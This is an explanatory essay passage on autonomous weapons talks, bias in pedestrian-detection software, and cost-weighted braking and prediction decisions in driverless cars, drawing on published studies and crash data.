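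Opponents add that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a wrongful killing. People choose the threshold and decide where to use the weapon, so they can still be responsible. But proving a war crime generally requires showing what the accused intended or knew, which would be difficult if the accused were a programmer who wrote the software years earlier. This is a good reason to require a named commander to decide when and where such a weapon operates, whichever side is right about its accuracy.

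The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and restrict all others. Under such a ban, a machine would not have to judge who is a civilian. In August 2026 the ICRC published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026), and in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) it called on governments to establish rules.

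A ban would mean losing whatever lives a very accurate machine might save. It still seems reasonable for now, because no army has published evidence that a machine can make this judgement reliably in combat, and most of the people who would bear the risk of a mistake have no say in whether the machine is used.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries wanted them, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that seven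 countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push for a treaty within a year.

After an all-night session that ended early on 21 November, the members settled for a weaker mandate. They will try to develop an instrument "by consensus" within two years, but have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations and that discussions will now run until 2028. Headlines called the outcome both an agreement and a collapse. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting, called it a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots warned that the delay puts civilians at risk.

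Three days later, Mirjana Spoljaric argued in a statement to the UN Security Council, *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of war beyond human control.

States that have ratified Additional Protocol I must still apply Article 50(1), whatever weapons they use. The mandate does not settle how they should apply it to a machine, and any one of the 128 members can block an answer. Some observers and former military officers therefore want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. Governments took that route to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither treaty.

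## Who is missed more often than others?

Researchers have compared how often pedestrian-detection software makes errors for different groups of people. This kind of check would have helped in Baltimore County. It matters because the average error rate can fall while the risk to one group rises.

Suppose 960 adults and 40 children cross in front of a car. Its detector misses 48 of the adults (5%) and 16 of the children (40%), for an overall miss rate of 6.4%. After an update, it misses 24 adults (2.5%) and 24 children (60%). The overall rate falls to 4.8%, so a developer who tracks only that number will call the update an improvement, even though the car now misses more children. Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes is also an average, so it does not by itself rule out a smaller reduction for children.

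### Children and skin tone

Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the leading detectors of the time did clearly worse on children. In the best-known study since then, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues ran eight detectors, four general-purpose and four built for pedestrians, on 8,311 street images from vehicle-mounted cameras. The images came from four collections, one of which already had skin-tone labels. Two people labelled each pedestrian's age group and gender, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers kept only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely obscured, so they were fairly easy to detect.

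The 2023 version reported that the detectors missed 38.58% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.05% of light-skinned ones, a gap of 7.52 points. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), spread the figure widely. But *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the revised version published in a journal in 2025, reported that the detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians more often, by 0.44 points.

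Between the two versions' tables, the skin-tone results changed only for the general-purpose detectors, not for the four pedestrian-specific ones. Two of the general-purpose detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, had produced nearly all of the original gap. The other six detectors had an average gap of about a quarter of a percentage point. In the 2023 version, YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 306 of the 789 dark-skinned pedestrians (38.78%). The revised figures work out to 30 for YOLOX and 35 for RetinaNet. Such a large drop on the same images suggests that the researchers corrected a mistake in how they ran or scored these detectors, though the tables do not show what it was.

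The age gap remained after the revision. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, and all eight did worse on children. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, so the overall miss rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the rate for adults. The gap persisted when the researchers removed up to 80% of the adults from the test, so the shortage of children in the test images did not cause it.

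At night, the gap in miss rates between children and adults widens to 25.48 percentage points, and the miss rate is 3.37 points higher for women than for men. The revised paper finds no significant skin-tone gap at night, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the night images appear to include only 116 dark-skinned pedestrians. With so few people, chance alone could produce a gap of ten points in either direction for a detector that misses half of all pedestrians. An earlier study found slightly lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light, so the question is still open.

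The 44% miss rate for children comes from research detectors working on single camera images. It can't be applied directly to a robotaxi, which combines many frames and usually has lidar and radar as well. Combining frames helps less than it would if misses were independent, because a child who is small and far away in one frame is still small and far away in the next. With independent misses, a detector that misses 44% of children in one frame would miss a child ten times in a row only about once in 3,800 tries. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, said in the press release that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems and so almost certainly have the same problem. That is plausible for age, but it's an inference, because the companies keep their software private.

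Tests of whole cars suggest the same pattern but are not conclusive. The motoring site WhichCar reported that in 2019 tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, cars with automatic braking hit child dummies 89% of the time and adult dummies 60% of the time, at 20 mph in daylight. But according to AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), the child dummy darted out from between two parked cars, while the adult dummy crossed the road in the open. The cars therefore had less time to respond to the child, regardless of how well they could detect it.

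### Posture and hidden legs

A detector can also miss the same person more often in one posture than in another. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. Labels gave the positions of 17 joints and marked which were hidden, so software could work out each person's posture. The results below are averages for a confidence cut-off of 0.25.

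| Comparison | Difference in miss rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| A hip, knee or ankle is hidden, rather than visible | 21.1 higher |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist is hidden, rather than visible | 12.2 higher |
| Part of the head is hidden, rather than visible | 4.7 higher |
| Legs straight and together, rather than apart or bent | 6.8 higher |
| Side view, rather than back view | 6.3 higher |
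| Side view, rather than front view | 3.0 higher |
| An elbow is bent, rather than both straight | 4.9 lower |

Some of these conditions occur in dangerous situations. Legs together usually means that someone is standing still, perhaps waiting to cross, and a side view usually means that someone is crossing. A parked car hides the legs first. The woman with the pushchair, standing at the kerb behind a van, would be harder to detect for at least two reasons. People who carry or push things tend to bend their elbows, which would help her a little. The evidence about such people is only indirect, because the study did not label what they were holding.

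The cut-off affects these gaps as well as the overall miss rate. With the larger of two versions of the YOLOv12 detector, the extra miss rate for people with their legs together grew from 4.6 points with no cut-off to 12.1 at 0.25 and 14.8 at 0.5. An engineer who raises the cut-off to reduce false alarms therefore also shifts risk towards people standing still. A large gap is not inevitable, since the best detector in the study, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6% of people at 0.25 and had a gap of only 1.7 points for leg position.

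### Reflective clothing

Clothing meant to make pedestrians more visible can make them harder for a car to detect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night, varying the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. One outfit had reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern similar to that on road workers' uniforms. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows the average percentage by which each car reduced its speed with its headlights dipped.

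| Car and street lighting | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester, none or 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of all runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%, a single run at 10 lux. Human drivers quickly recognise a person from the way reflective strips on clothing move, but the strips probably confused the Honda's and Mazda's systems. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, blame either inadequate hardware or detection software that cannot cope with different clothes. The problem is hard to excuse as a limit of the technology, because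 the Subaru was on sale in the same year and avoided the dummy in nearly every run.

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports a similar test with four newer cars and a full high-visibility outfit, run five times per car in each condition. At night, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothes, compared with none of 16 in 2019, and in 13 of 20 when it wore the high-visibility outfit. The outfit did no harm on average, but results varied by car. With the outfit, the Chevrolet went from one success to three and the Tesla from four to five, while the Honda went from two to none and never sounded a warning. The Toyota avoided the dummy every time. Five runs are too few to prove much about one car, but the Honda's result agrees with what IIHS found.

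These systems assist a human driver and are much simpler than a robotaxi's, but they are in far more cars. According to AAA, about 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen at night.

### Wheelchairs and the missing label

There is little data for measuring how often detectors miss wheelchair users. The nuScenes dataset, a widely used public collection of driving data, has 208,240 labels for adults, 2,066 for children, 1,072 for pushchairs and 503 for wheelchairs, according to *data card nuScenes*. The nuScenes detection contest, which many researchers use as a benchmark, merged adults, children, police officers and construction workers into a single "pedestrian" class but mapped wheelchairs and pushchairs to "void", according to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020). A team that trains on the contest's classes therefore gets the same result whether or not its system detects wheelchair users.

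In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) tried to fill this gap with about 28,000 images of people using wheelchairs, walking frames or canes, or pushing someone else's wheelchair. Graduate students played all the parts, and the camera stood on a four-metre pole in a Montreal car park. The best of seven detectors trained on these images scored 49.5% on a combined measure of precision and recall. Detectors also lost marks for confusing the nine kinds of pedestrian they had to tell apart, so the score is not a miss rate. Mistaking a cane user for an ordinary pedestrian is a much smaller error than detecting nobody. The images are useful for training, but the study does not show how often a driverless car misses someone in a wheelchair.

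### What more data and other sensors can fix

The missing label is the easiest cause to remove. Moving wheelchairs and pushchairs from "void" to "pedestrian" takes a few lines of code, though 503 examples may still be too few to train on. Lidar also helps, because it can detect a solid object without classifying it. But detection is not enough if the planner then treats the object as stationary, as Uber's did in Tempe with objects classified as "other".

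Size is harder to fix. Li and colleagues found that children, like missed pedestrians in general, take up less of the image. If a detector needs a figure to reach a certain height in the image and first finds a 1.7-metre adult at 60 metres, it will first find a 1.1-metre child at about 39 metres. At 30 mph, the car needs about 26 metres to stop on a dry road, so it can stop for either of them. On a wet road it needs 51 metres and can stop only for the adult. Training on more pictures of children won't make them look bigger, but a sharper camera would help, and so would driving more slowly where children are likely. Size does not fully explain the gaps between postures, which all remained when Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis on the larger figures alone.

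More training data has mixed effects. When the same researchers trained a small general-purpose detector further on pictures of pedestrians, the penalty for having legs together fell from 11.4 points to 5.4, and the penalty for hidden legs also shrank. But the gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 points to 7.9. King's College London attributed the skin-tone gap to unbalanced training images, but if a processing mistake produced that gap, there was little real difference for the training data to explain.

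Darkness is mostly a problem for cameras, because lidar supplies its own light. Better headlights help. In the IIHS test, the Honda slowed by 40% for the dummy in black when it used full beams, and otherwise didn't slow at all. Thermal cameras detect body heat, but they still need balanced training data. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) describes earlier work in which detectors with thermal imaging performed poorly on new data because their training data was unbalanced.

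### Equal in what respect?

The studies by Li and Khoshkdahan both measure fairness as the difference between two groups' miss rates. By that measure, CSP is the fairest on age of the eight detectors in Li's study. It misses about 38% of adults and 50% of children, a gap of 13 points. Faster R-CNN misses about 5% of adults and 26% of children, a gap of 21 points. Yet Faster R-CNN is safer for children because it misses about half as many of them.

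Ratios of success rates can also mislead. Li and colleagues mention the four-fifths rule from US law, under which one group's success rate should be at least 80% of another's. A detector that finds 99% of adults and 95% of children passes easily, although it misses children five times as often as adults.

Equal miss rates also don't produce equal injuries, because some people are more likely to be hurt when a car fails to detect them. Suppose 1 in 10,000 missed adults is seriously injured, and 1 in 5,000 missed children. The table compares injuries per 100 million crossings by each group for four hypothetical detectors.

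| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Adult injuries | Child injuries | What it achieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4% | 4% | 400 | 800 | Equal miss rates |
| B | 6% | 3% | 600 | 600 | Equal risk of injury |
| C | 2% | 2.5% | 200 | 500 | Lowest risk for the worse-off group |
| D | 1% | 4% | 100 | 800 | Fewest injuries overall, if most pedestrians are adults |

C is safer than A or B for both adults and children, so it would be wrong to choose either of them when C is available. Equality of either kind is therefore a poor goal, but a large gap is still a good reason to investigate.

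The choice between C and D is much harder. If adults make 97% of the crossings, then in every 100 million crossings C injures 194 adults and 15 children, and D injures 97 adults and 24 children. C therefore injures nine fewer children but 97 more adults. Strict priority for the worse-off group requires choosing C, but that choice is justified only if a child's injury counts for about 11 times as much as an adult's. Giving children some extra weight is easier to defend than giving them absolute priority, and it is better to look for a detector that improves on both C and D.

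A car could treat pedestrians unfairly even if its detector worked equally well for every group, because the planner controls whether the car yields. Human drivers yield less readily to some pedestrians depending on their race and gender, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* warns that cars whose decisions come from language models can acquire the same bias.

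## How should the cost of each mistake be weighed?

Anyone choosing between a detector that misses more adults and one that misses more children must decide how bad each kind of miss is. Designers face a similar decision whenever software turns a classifier's probabilities into a single label, but the usual method of choosing the label hides that decision.

Most software picks the most probable label. *What should AI see?* gives the example of an object that a classifier rates 51% likely to be road and 49% likely to be a human. The usual rule labels it "road", and a car that acts on the label drives on. This rule produces the fewest wrong labels over many objects, but it is the best rule only if all wrong labels are equally bad. Almost everyone thinks that driving into a person is worse than braking for an empty road.

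### From probabilities to a decision

The alternative is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. The designer first fills in a cost matrix, a table stating how bad it is to mistake each category for each other one. For every label k that it could choose, the software then calculates

expected cost of k = Σ c(k, y) × p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the object really belongs to category y, and c(k, y) is the cost of choosing k when it does. A correct label costs nothing.

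Suppose something is 60% likely to be street and 40% likely to be a dog, and mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as mistaking street for a dog. The label "street" has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and "dog" has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The software should choose "dog", even though "street" is more probable. If both mistakes cost 1, the expected costs are 0.4 and 0.6, and the software should choose "street". With equal costs like these, a label's expected cost is the probability that it is wrong, so the most probable label always has the lowest expected cost. Always picking the most probable label therefore amounts to using a cost matrix in which every mistake has the same cost.

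The rule becomes simpler when the car has only two options, braking and driving on. Let p be the probability that a person is in the way, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and driving on has an expected cost of p × M. The two are equal at

p* = F ÷ (F + M)

and the car should brake whenever p is higher than that. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 100, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this threshold and pointed out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. By the same reasoning, a car should brake for the woman with the pushchair at a 40% chance that she is a pedestrian, and also at 15% or 5%.

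The right threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so any threshold implies a ratio between them. A threshold of 50% treats both mistakes as equally bad, and one of 20% treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. If the software's confidence scores are accurate, the wind farm's 89% threshold treats a needless stop as about eight times as bad as a missed eagle, which the operators may not have intended. Uber's one-second hold on emergency braking also implied a weighting of this kind, although nobody had to state how bad hitting a pedestrian would be.

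### One network, three cost matrices

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, made this argument explicit for driverless cars. They used a trained network that assigns a category to every pixel of a street photograph, and changed only the rule that turned its probabilities into labels. They called the usual rule "robotistic". Their "altruistic" rule set the cost of mistaking a person for road at 1,000 and the cost of the reverse mistake at 1. Their "egoistic" rule put the passenger first, with a cost of 1,000 for mistaking a building for road but only 10 for mistaking a person for road.

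The table gives their results for people in the part of the image directly ahead of the car. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Cost matrix | Recall | Precision | False person pixels per 100 real ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotistic (usual rule) | 94.98% | 89.87% | 11 |
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 143 |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 5 |

The same network produced all three results, so the 30-point range in recall comes entirely from the costs. For every 100 pixels that show a person, switching from the usual rule to the altruistic matrix finds about 5 more and falsely labels about 132 other pixels as a person, or 27 for each pixel gained. The switch makes sense for anyone who thinks missing a person pixel is more than 27 times as bad as falsely labeling one.

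These are shares of pixels, so missing 5% of them does not mean missing 5% of the pedestrians. The missed pixels still matter, because the network mostly made mistakes on people who were partly hidden, for example behind a car. The egoistic matrix would also be bad for the passenger. Only 15% of the pixels labelled "building" in the same area were correct, so the car would overlook pedestrians and brake for buildings that weren't there. Chan and colleagues chose their numbers ad hoc and did not recommend any of the matrices.

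They also discuss a rule that sets the cost of overlooking a category in inverse proportion to how common it is. This helps protect people, who take up few pixels in street photographs. The rule may look mathematically natural, but it has little to do with harm, since it would give the same protection to any equally rare kind of object.

### Asking the public

Between June 2019 and November 2020, the same research group asked the public how heavily to weigh each mistake. *What should AI see?* reports that 520 people answered 5,045 questions. Each participant imagined being either a passenger in a driverless car or someone outside it. They looked at a street photograph with one object highlighted, then rated how bad it would be to mistake that object for each of five other categories. The scale ran from 1 to 1,000,000, where 1 meant no worse than mistaking a car for a bus.

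The researchers then applied the average ratings to a network's probabilities. They counted a person as overlooked if the network labelled fewer than half of that person's pixels correctly. Within 46.5 metres, the braking distance they assumed for 50 km/h, the network overlooked 745 people under the usual rule and 534 with the passengers' ratings, which is 28% fewer. Precision for humans fell from 88.2% to 85.0%, while average precision across all categories fell more, from 94.0% to 85.9%.

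With the ratings from people who imagined being outside the car, the system overlooked 607 people, 73 more than with the passengers' ratings. This happened even though the outside group rated mistaking a person for road at about 320,000 on average, compared with 55,000 for the passengers. The higher rating didn't lead to fewer overlooked people because the group also rated the opposite mistake, labelling something else as a person, higher than the passengers did, and only the ratios between ratings affect the result. A participant who moved every slider to a million to make the car as careful as possible would therefore have ended up with the usual rule.

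Participants rated the survey's difficulty at 3.04 out of 5, and several wrote that they struggled with the scale. The paper suggests that future surveys show people the consequences of their answers. That would be a large improvement, because most people can say how many needless stops they would accept to avoid hitting one pedestrian, but few can fill in a matrix with 30 costs.

### Needless braking injures people too

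A low threshold makes most stops needless. Suppose a car's software assesses a million objects near its lane, and 100 of them are people it is about to hit. The detector flags 99% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, so the car brakes hard 99 times for people and 9,999 times needlessly. If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a collision does 100, the needless stops cause 9,999 units of harm and the necessary ones prevent 9,900. The car would do slightly less harm without the detector.

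Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) raised this problem for collision alarms in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Real emergencies are rare. In a year-long field test, NHTSA followed 150 trucks with collision-avoidance systems for more than three million miles and found no rear-end crashes of the kind the systems are meant to prevent, though the systems may have prevented some. The analysts sampled 6,000 activations.

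This is a good argument against careless use of the expected-cost rule, but not against the rule. In the example, a flagged object has a 99 in 10,098 chance, or 0.98%, of being a person in danger. This is just under the 0.99% threshold, so under the rule the car should not brake hard. A designer goes wrong by treating the detector's 99% success rate as the probability of danger.

The harm from a needless stop is harder to estimate. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because their emergency braking could come on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the company had received 376 reports about the system, including four crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, with four alleged injuries. That is one alleged injury for every 94 reports. If every missed pedestrian is injured, a miss causes about 94 times as many injuries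 as a false alarm, close to the ratio of 100 in the example. The true ratio is probably much higher, because owners are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt, and a car usually does more harm to a pedestrian than to people in another car.

False braking does more harm in heavy vehicles. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers 347 reports of possible false braking in Daimler trucks. Twenty-four involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death.

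Caution towards one vulnerable person can also injure another. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox's self-driving cars contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, three of whom were hurt. In one collision, according to the chronology NHTSA published with the recall, a car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Zoox considered the risk low but updated its software.

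Automatic braking is still useful. In *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) matched equipment data from carmakers with police reports on 21.2 million crashes and found that emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes in half. But the evidence counts against assigning the same cost to every false alarm. Elkan notes that costs can differ from case to case. The cost of approving a fraudulent payment, for example, depends on its size. If the road behind is empty, a needless stop might cost 0.1 instead of 1, and the threshold for braking falls to 0.1%. If a motorcycle is close behind, the stop might cost 10, and the threshold rises to about 9%.

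False alarms do further harm when a human has to respond, because people may stop paying attention. In an experiment described in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored hazard warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. Other simulator studies found that people kept responding to imperfect warnings, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

### Who may set the numbers?

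Many people would be uneasy about a car company deciding how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to stop unnecessarily. The company earns money from a smooth ride, and the pedestrian has no say. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a paper on misread traffic signs, illustrates this worry. It describes its costs as "user-specific" and builds them from items such as likely fines and vehicle damage. Those are real costs to the owner, but they are a poor measure of the harm a misread stop sign does to other people.

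Chan and colleagues reply that leaving out the cost matrix does not remove the developer's choice, because the usual rule of picking the most probable label already contains one. That is correct, but it shows only that somebody has to choose, not that the developer has the right to. A regulator or court can at least question a published cost ratio of 100 to 1, whereas hardly anyone objects to picking the most probable label.

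A survey would give the numbers more legitimacy, but a majority can undervalue a minority, and the public survey produced results that its participants probably didn't intend. An expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended that such decisions be made through discussion with the wider public and other affected groups. It would make sense for public bodies to set limits on outcomes, such as how many pedestrians a car may miss within its braking distance and how many needless hard stops it may make per million miles. Engineers could then find the costs that keep the car within those limits.

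Regulators already influence these choices, but usually after the fact and in response to only one kind of mistake. Hyundai described its braking software as "conservatively tuned", and its remedy was to retune it to brake closer to when drivers expect. The recall report includes no estimate of how much later the new version will react to real dangers. Drivers complained about the false alarms, but a pedestrian cannot know that a car would have braked earlier under the old settings.

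### Refusing to price a life

Some people object to weighing these mistakes at all because they think it is wrong to put any number on a life. They would prefer a fixed rule, such as treating every doubtful object as a person. Germany's ethics commission came close to such a rule when it put the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations. Chan and colleagues note that, read strictly, that requirement would never allow the software to mistake a human for anything else.

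In the threshold formula, that means making the cost of a miss infinite, which lowers the threshold to zero. The usual classifier gives every category at least a tiny probability, so the car would brake even for shadows and be unable to complete a trip. A workable rule has to define "doubtful", and whoever defines it accepts some risk of hitting a person. A cost can also be something other than money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples. In the Las Vegas crash, the costs to compare were a risk to a cyclist and a risk to a motorcyclist, and refusing to compare them would not have protected either person.

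The commission leaves room for this kind of weighing. Its ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reasons that such programming does not target any particular person and lowers everyone's risk equally. A cost matrix fixed in advance, with one category for all humans, seems to avoid targeting anyone. Lowering everyone's risk equally is much harder, because detectors miss children more often than adults.

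Still, fixed rules have the practical advantage of not depending on estimated probabilities. The expected-cost rule works only if those probabilities are accurate, and a threshold of 1% relies on numbers that are very hard to check. Suppose an overconfident classifier reports a 0.5% chance of a person for each object in a group, and 5% of the objects are people. If braking needlessly costs 1 and hitting a person costs 100, the software calculates an expected cost of 0.5 for driving on, so the car does not brake. The true expected cost is 5, about five times the cost of braking. A rule that the car must treat any unidentified solid object in its path as a person does not use the faulty estimate, and an inspector can test it with a dummy and a measuring tape.

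But a rule that applies only in cases of doubt, like the law of war's presumption of civilian status, does not help when the classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong label. If it labels a child "dog" with 99% confidence, a rule for unidentified objects would not apply, while the expected-cost rule would still include the 1% chance of error. The two approaches work better together, with the fixed rule setting a minimum level of caution and expected costs determining how much more is needed.

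### A label costs nothing until the car acts on it

All the cost matrices above assign costs to labels, but people are harmed by the actions a system takes based on those labels. Elkan treats a prediction as a decision to act as if it were true, and gives a banking example of what goes wrong when designers forget this. A widely used dataset on German loan applicants came with a cost matrix that assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same amount of money in either case, so Elkan argues that the two costs should be equal.

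A matrix for driving can contain the same mistake if it assigns no cost to correctly labelling a person, because the car still brakes hard and the driver behind may still hit it. If hard braking costs 1 whether or not anyone is there, the threshold becomes F ÷ M, or 1% in the example, which is almost the same as 1 ÷ 101. But if a motorcycle close behind raises the cost of hard braking to 50, the threshold is 50% instead of 33%.

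Assigning a cost to each action also makes it possible to compare more than two. In the next table, which uses illustrative costs, the car can hold its speed, slow gently while its sensors gather more evidence, or brake hard. Slowing has a cost of 5 if a person is there, because the sensors may miss the person again.

| Action | Cost if a person is there | Cost if nobody is | Expected cost at p = 0.05% | At 1% | At 5% | At 40% |
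| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold speed | 100 | 0 | **0.05** | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Slow and look again | 5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | **0.15** | **0.35** | 2.06 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

At 1%, holding speed and braking hard are equally good, and slowing has about a seventh of the expected loss of either. Slowing is the best action for any probability between about 0.1% and 18%. A designer who considered only holding speed and braking hard would have argued about whether to brake at 1% or 2%, although slowing is better at both.

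Some evidence suggests that needless gentle slowdowns do little harm. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an investigation of about 25,900 reports that Teslas had slowed for no reason. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the agency identified no collisions. However, some of the slowdowns were quite sharp, and drivers could cancel them by pressing the accelerator, which no one can do in an empty robotaxi. Still, the contrast with the Daimler trucks suggests that how hard a vehicle brakes matters at least as much as how often it brakes needlessly.

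Slowing works only if the car still has enough room to stop afterwards. A car at 30 mph that is 40 metres from a possible pedestrian can slow at 2 metres per second squared for one second and still have about 28 metres left. It then needs about 21 metres to stop on a dry road, including a second to react. If it starts 30 metres away, only about 18 metres remain after that first second, which is not enough. The cost of slowing when a person is there might then be 60 instead of 5, which would make hard braking the better choice whenever the probability that a person is there is above 1.5%.

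Software can only choose between these actions if it can detect when its perception is unreliable. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested this in a simulator. They trained a driving program to cover 150 metres of straight road quickly without a collision, and sometimes deleted other vehicles from the picture it received. A program that got no warning of the deletions learned to drive defensively. One that received a signal identifying the missing vehicles adapted to the situation and generally finished faster, while still allowing for the risk. The signal was always correct, which can't be guaranteed in a real car, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit.

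The second look can be limited to areas where an object would change the planner's decision. The method in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) finds these areas by placing an imaginary object at different points on the road and checking whether the decision changes. It processed 6–8% of the pixels in the full images, yet scored higher on a combined measure of precision and recall than processing all of them. The main tests used an imaginary object the size of a vehicle, but a child could matter in places where a vehicle would not fit.

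## How can a machine act on several possible identities at once?

To weigh the consequences of a mistake, a planner needs the probability that someone will be in the way, which depends on what the object is and how things of that kind move. A planner that receives the probability of every class can evaluate a possible future for each one and weight it accordingly, instead of evaluating only the future that follows from the most likely label.

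### Weighting the predictions

The software predicts the object's movement separately for each class k, then combines the results:

chance of collision = Σ p(k) × (chance of collision if the object is a k)

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 mph and the woman with the pushchair is at the kerb 40 metres ahead, so the car will pass her in about three seconds. The classifier gives the same probabilities as before, and the chances of a collision are invented for illustration.

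| Class | Probability | Chance of a collision if the label is right and the car holds its speed | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown object (assumed static) | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian | 0.40 | 10% | 4.0% |
| Bicycle | 0.15 | 4% | 0.6% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 4.6% |

If the planner used only the most likely label, "unknown object", it would treat the object as one that never moves, calculate zero risk and hold its speed. The weighted prediction gives a risk of 4.6%, so the car has to slow down if the designers allow at most 1%. Slowing enough to stop in nine out of ten cases where she steps out would reduce the risk to about 0.5%.

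The limit should apply to the combined risk to everyone near the car. The chance of hitting at least one person is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so a planner can stay within the limit by keeping that sum below it. If four people each face a 0.4% risk, the sum is 1.6%, which exceeds a 1% limit even though each risk alone does not.

Ivanovic and colleagues compared two ways of building this into a forecasting model. One has a separate output for each class and mixes the outputs in proportion to the class probabilities, as in the table. Their own model, HAICU, instead takes the probabilities as an input, alongside position and speed, and learns how to use them. On the Tokyo data, HAICU's predictions three seconds ahead were off by 1.35 metres on average. The explicit mixture was off by 1.64 metres, worse than the 1.41 metres for a version of HAICU that received only the most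 likely label. The researchers think the mixture did badly because its outputs competed during training to explain the same path. The formula is still correct, but a network trained to follow it may not learn a good prediction for each class.

The probabilities therefore improved predictions by only 6 centimetres on average. A small average benefit is expected because most objects on a road are easy to classify, and the probabilities matter only for the doubtful ones. For one vehicle with a very uncertain label, they reduced the error at the end of the prediction by 3.9 metres.

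### Does it improve the driving?

A better forecast is useful only if it makes the car drive better. Shah and colleagues connected one planner to two forecasting models, HAICU and the older Trajectron++, which they say differs only in not using class probabilities. A third forecast assumed that every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction. They ran the tests in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving, with other vehicles that reacted to the car. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the car's earlier decisions affected the situations it faced later.

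| Result when planning 8 seconds ahead | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall nuPlan score (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress, as a share of an expert driver's | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision (seconds) | 2.52 | 1.19 | 1.69 |

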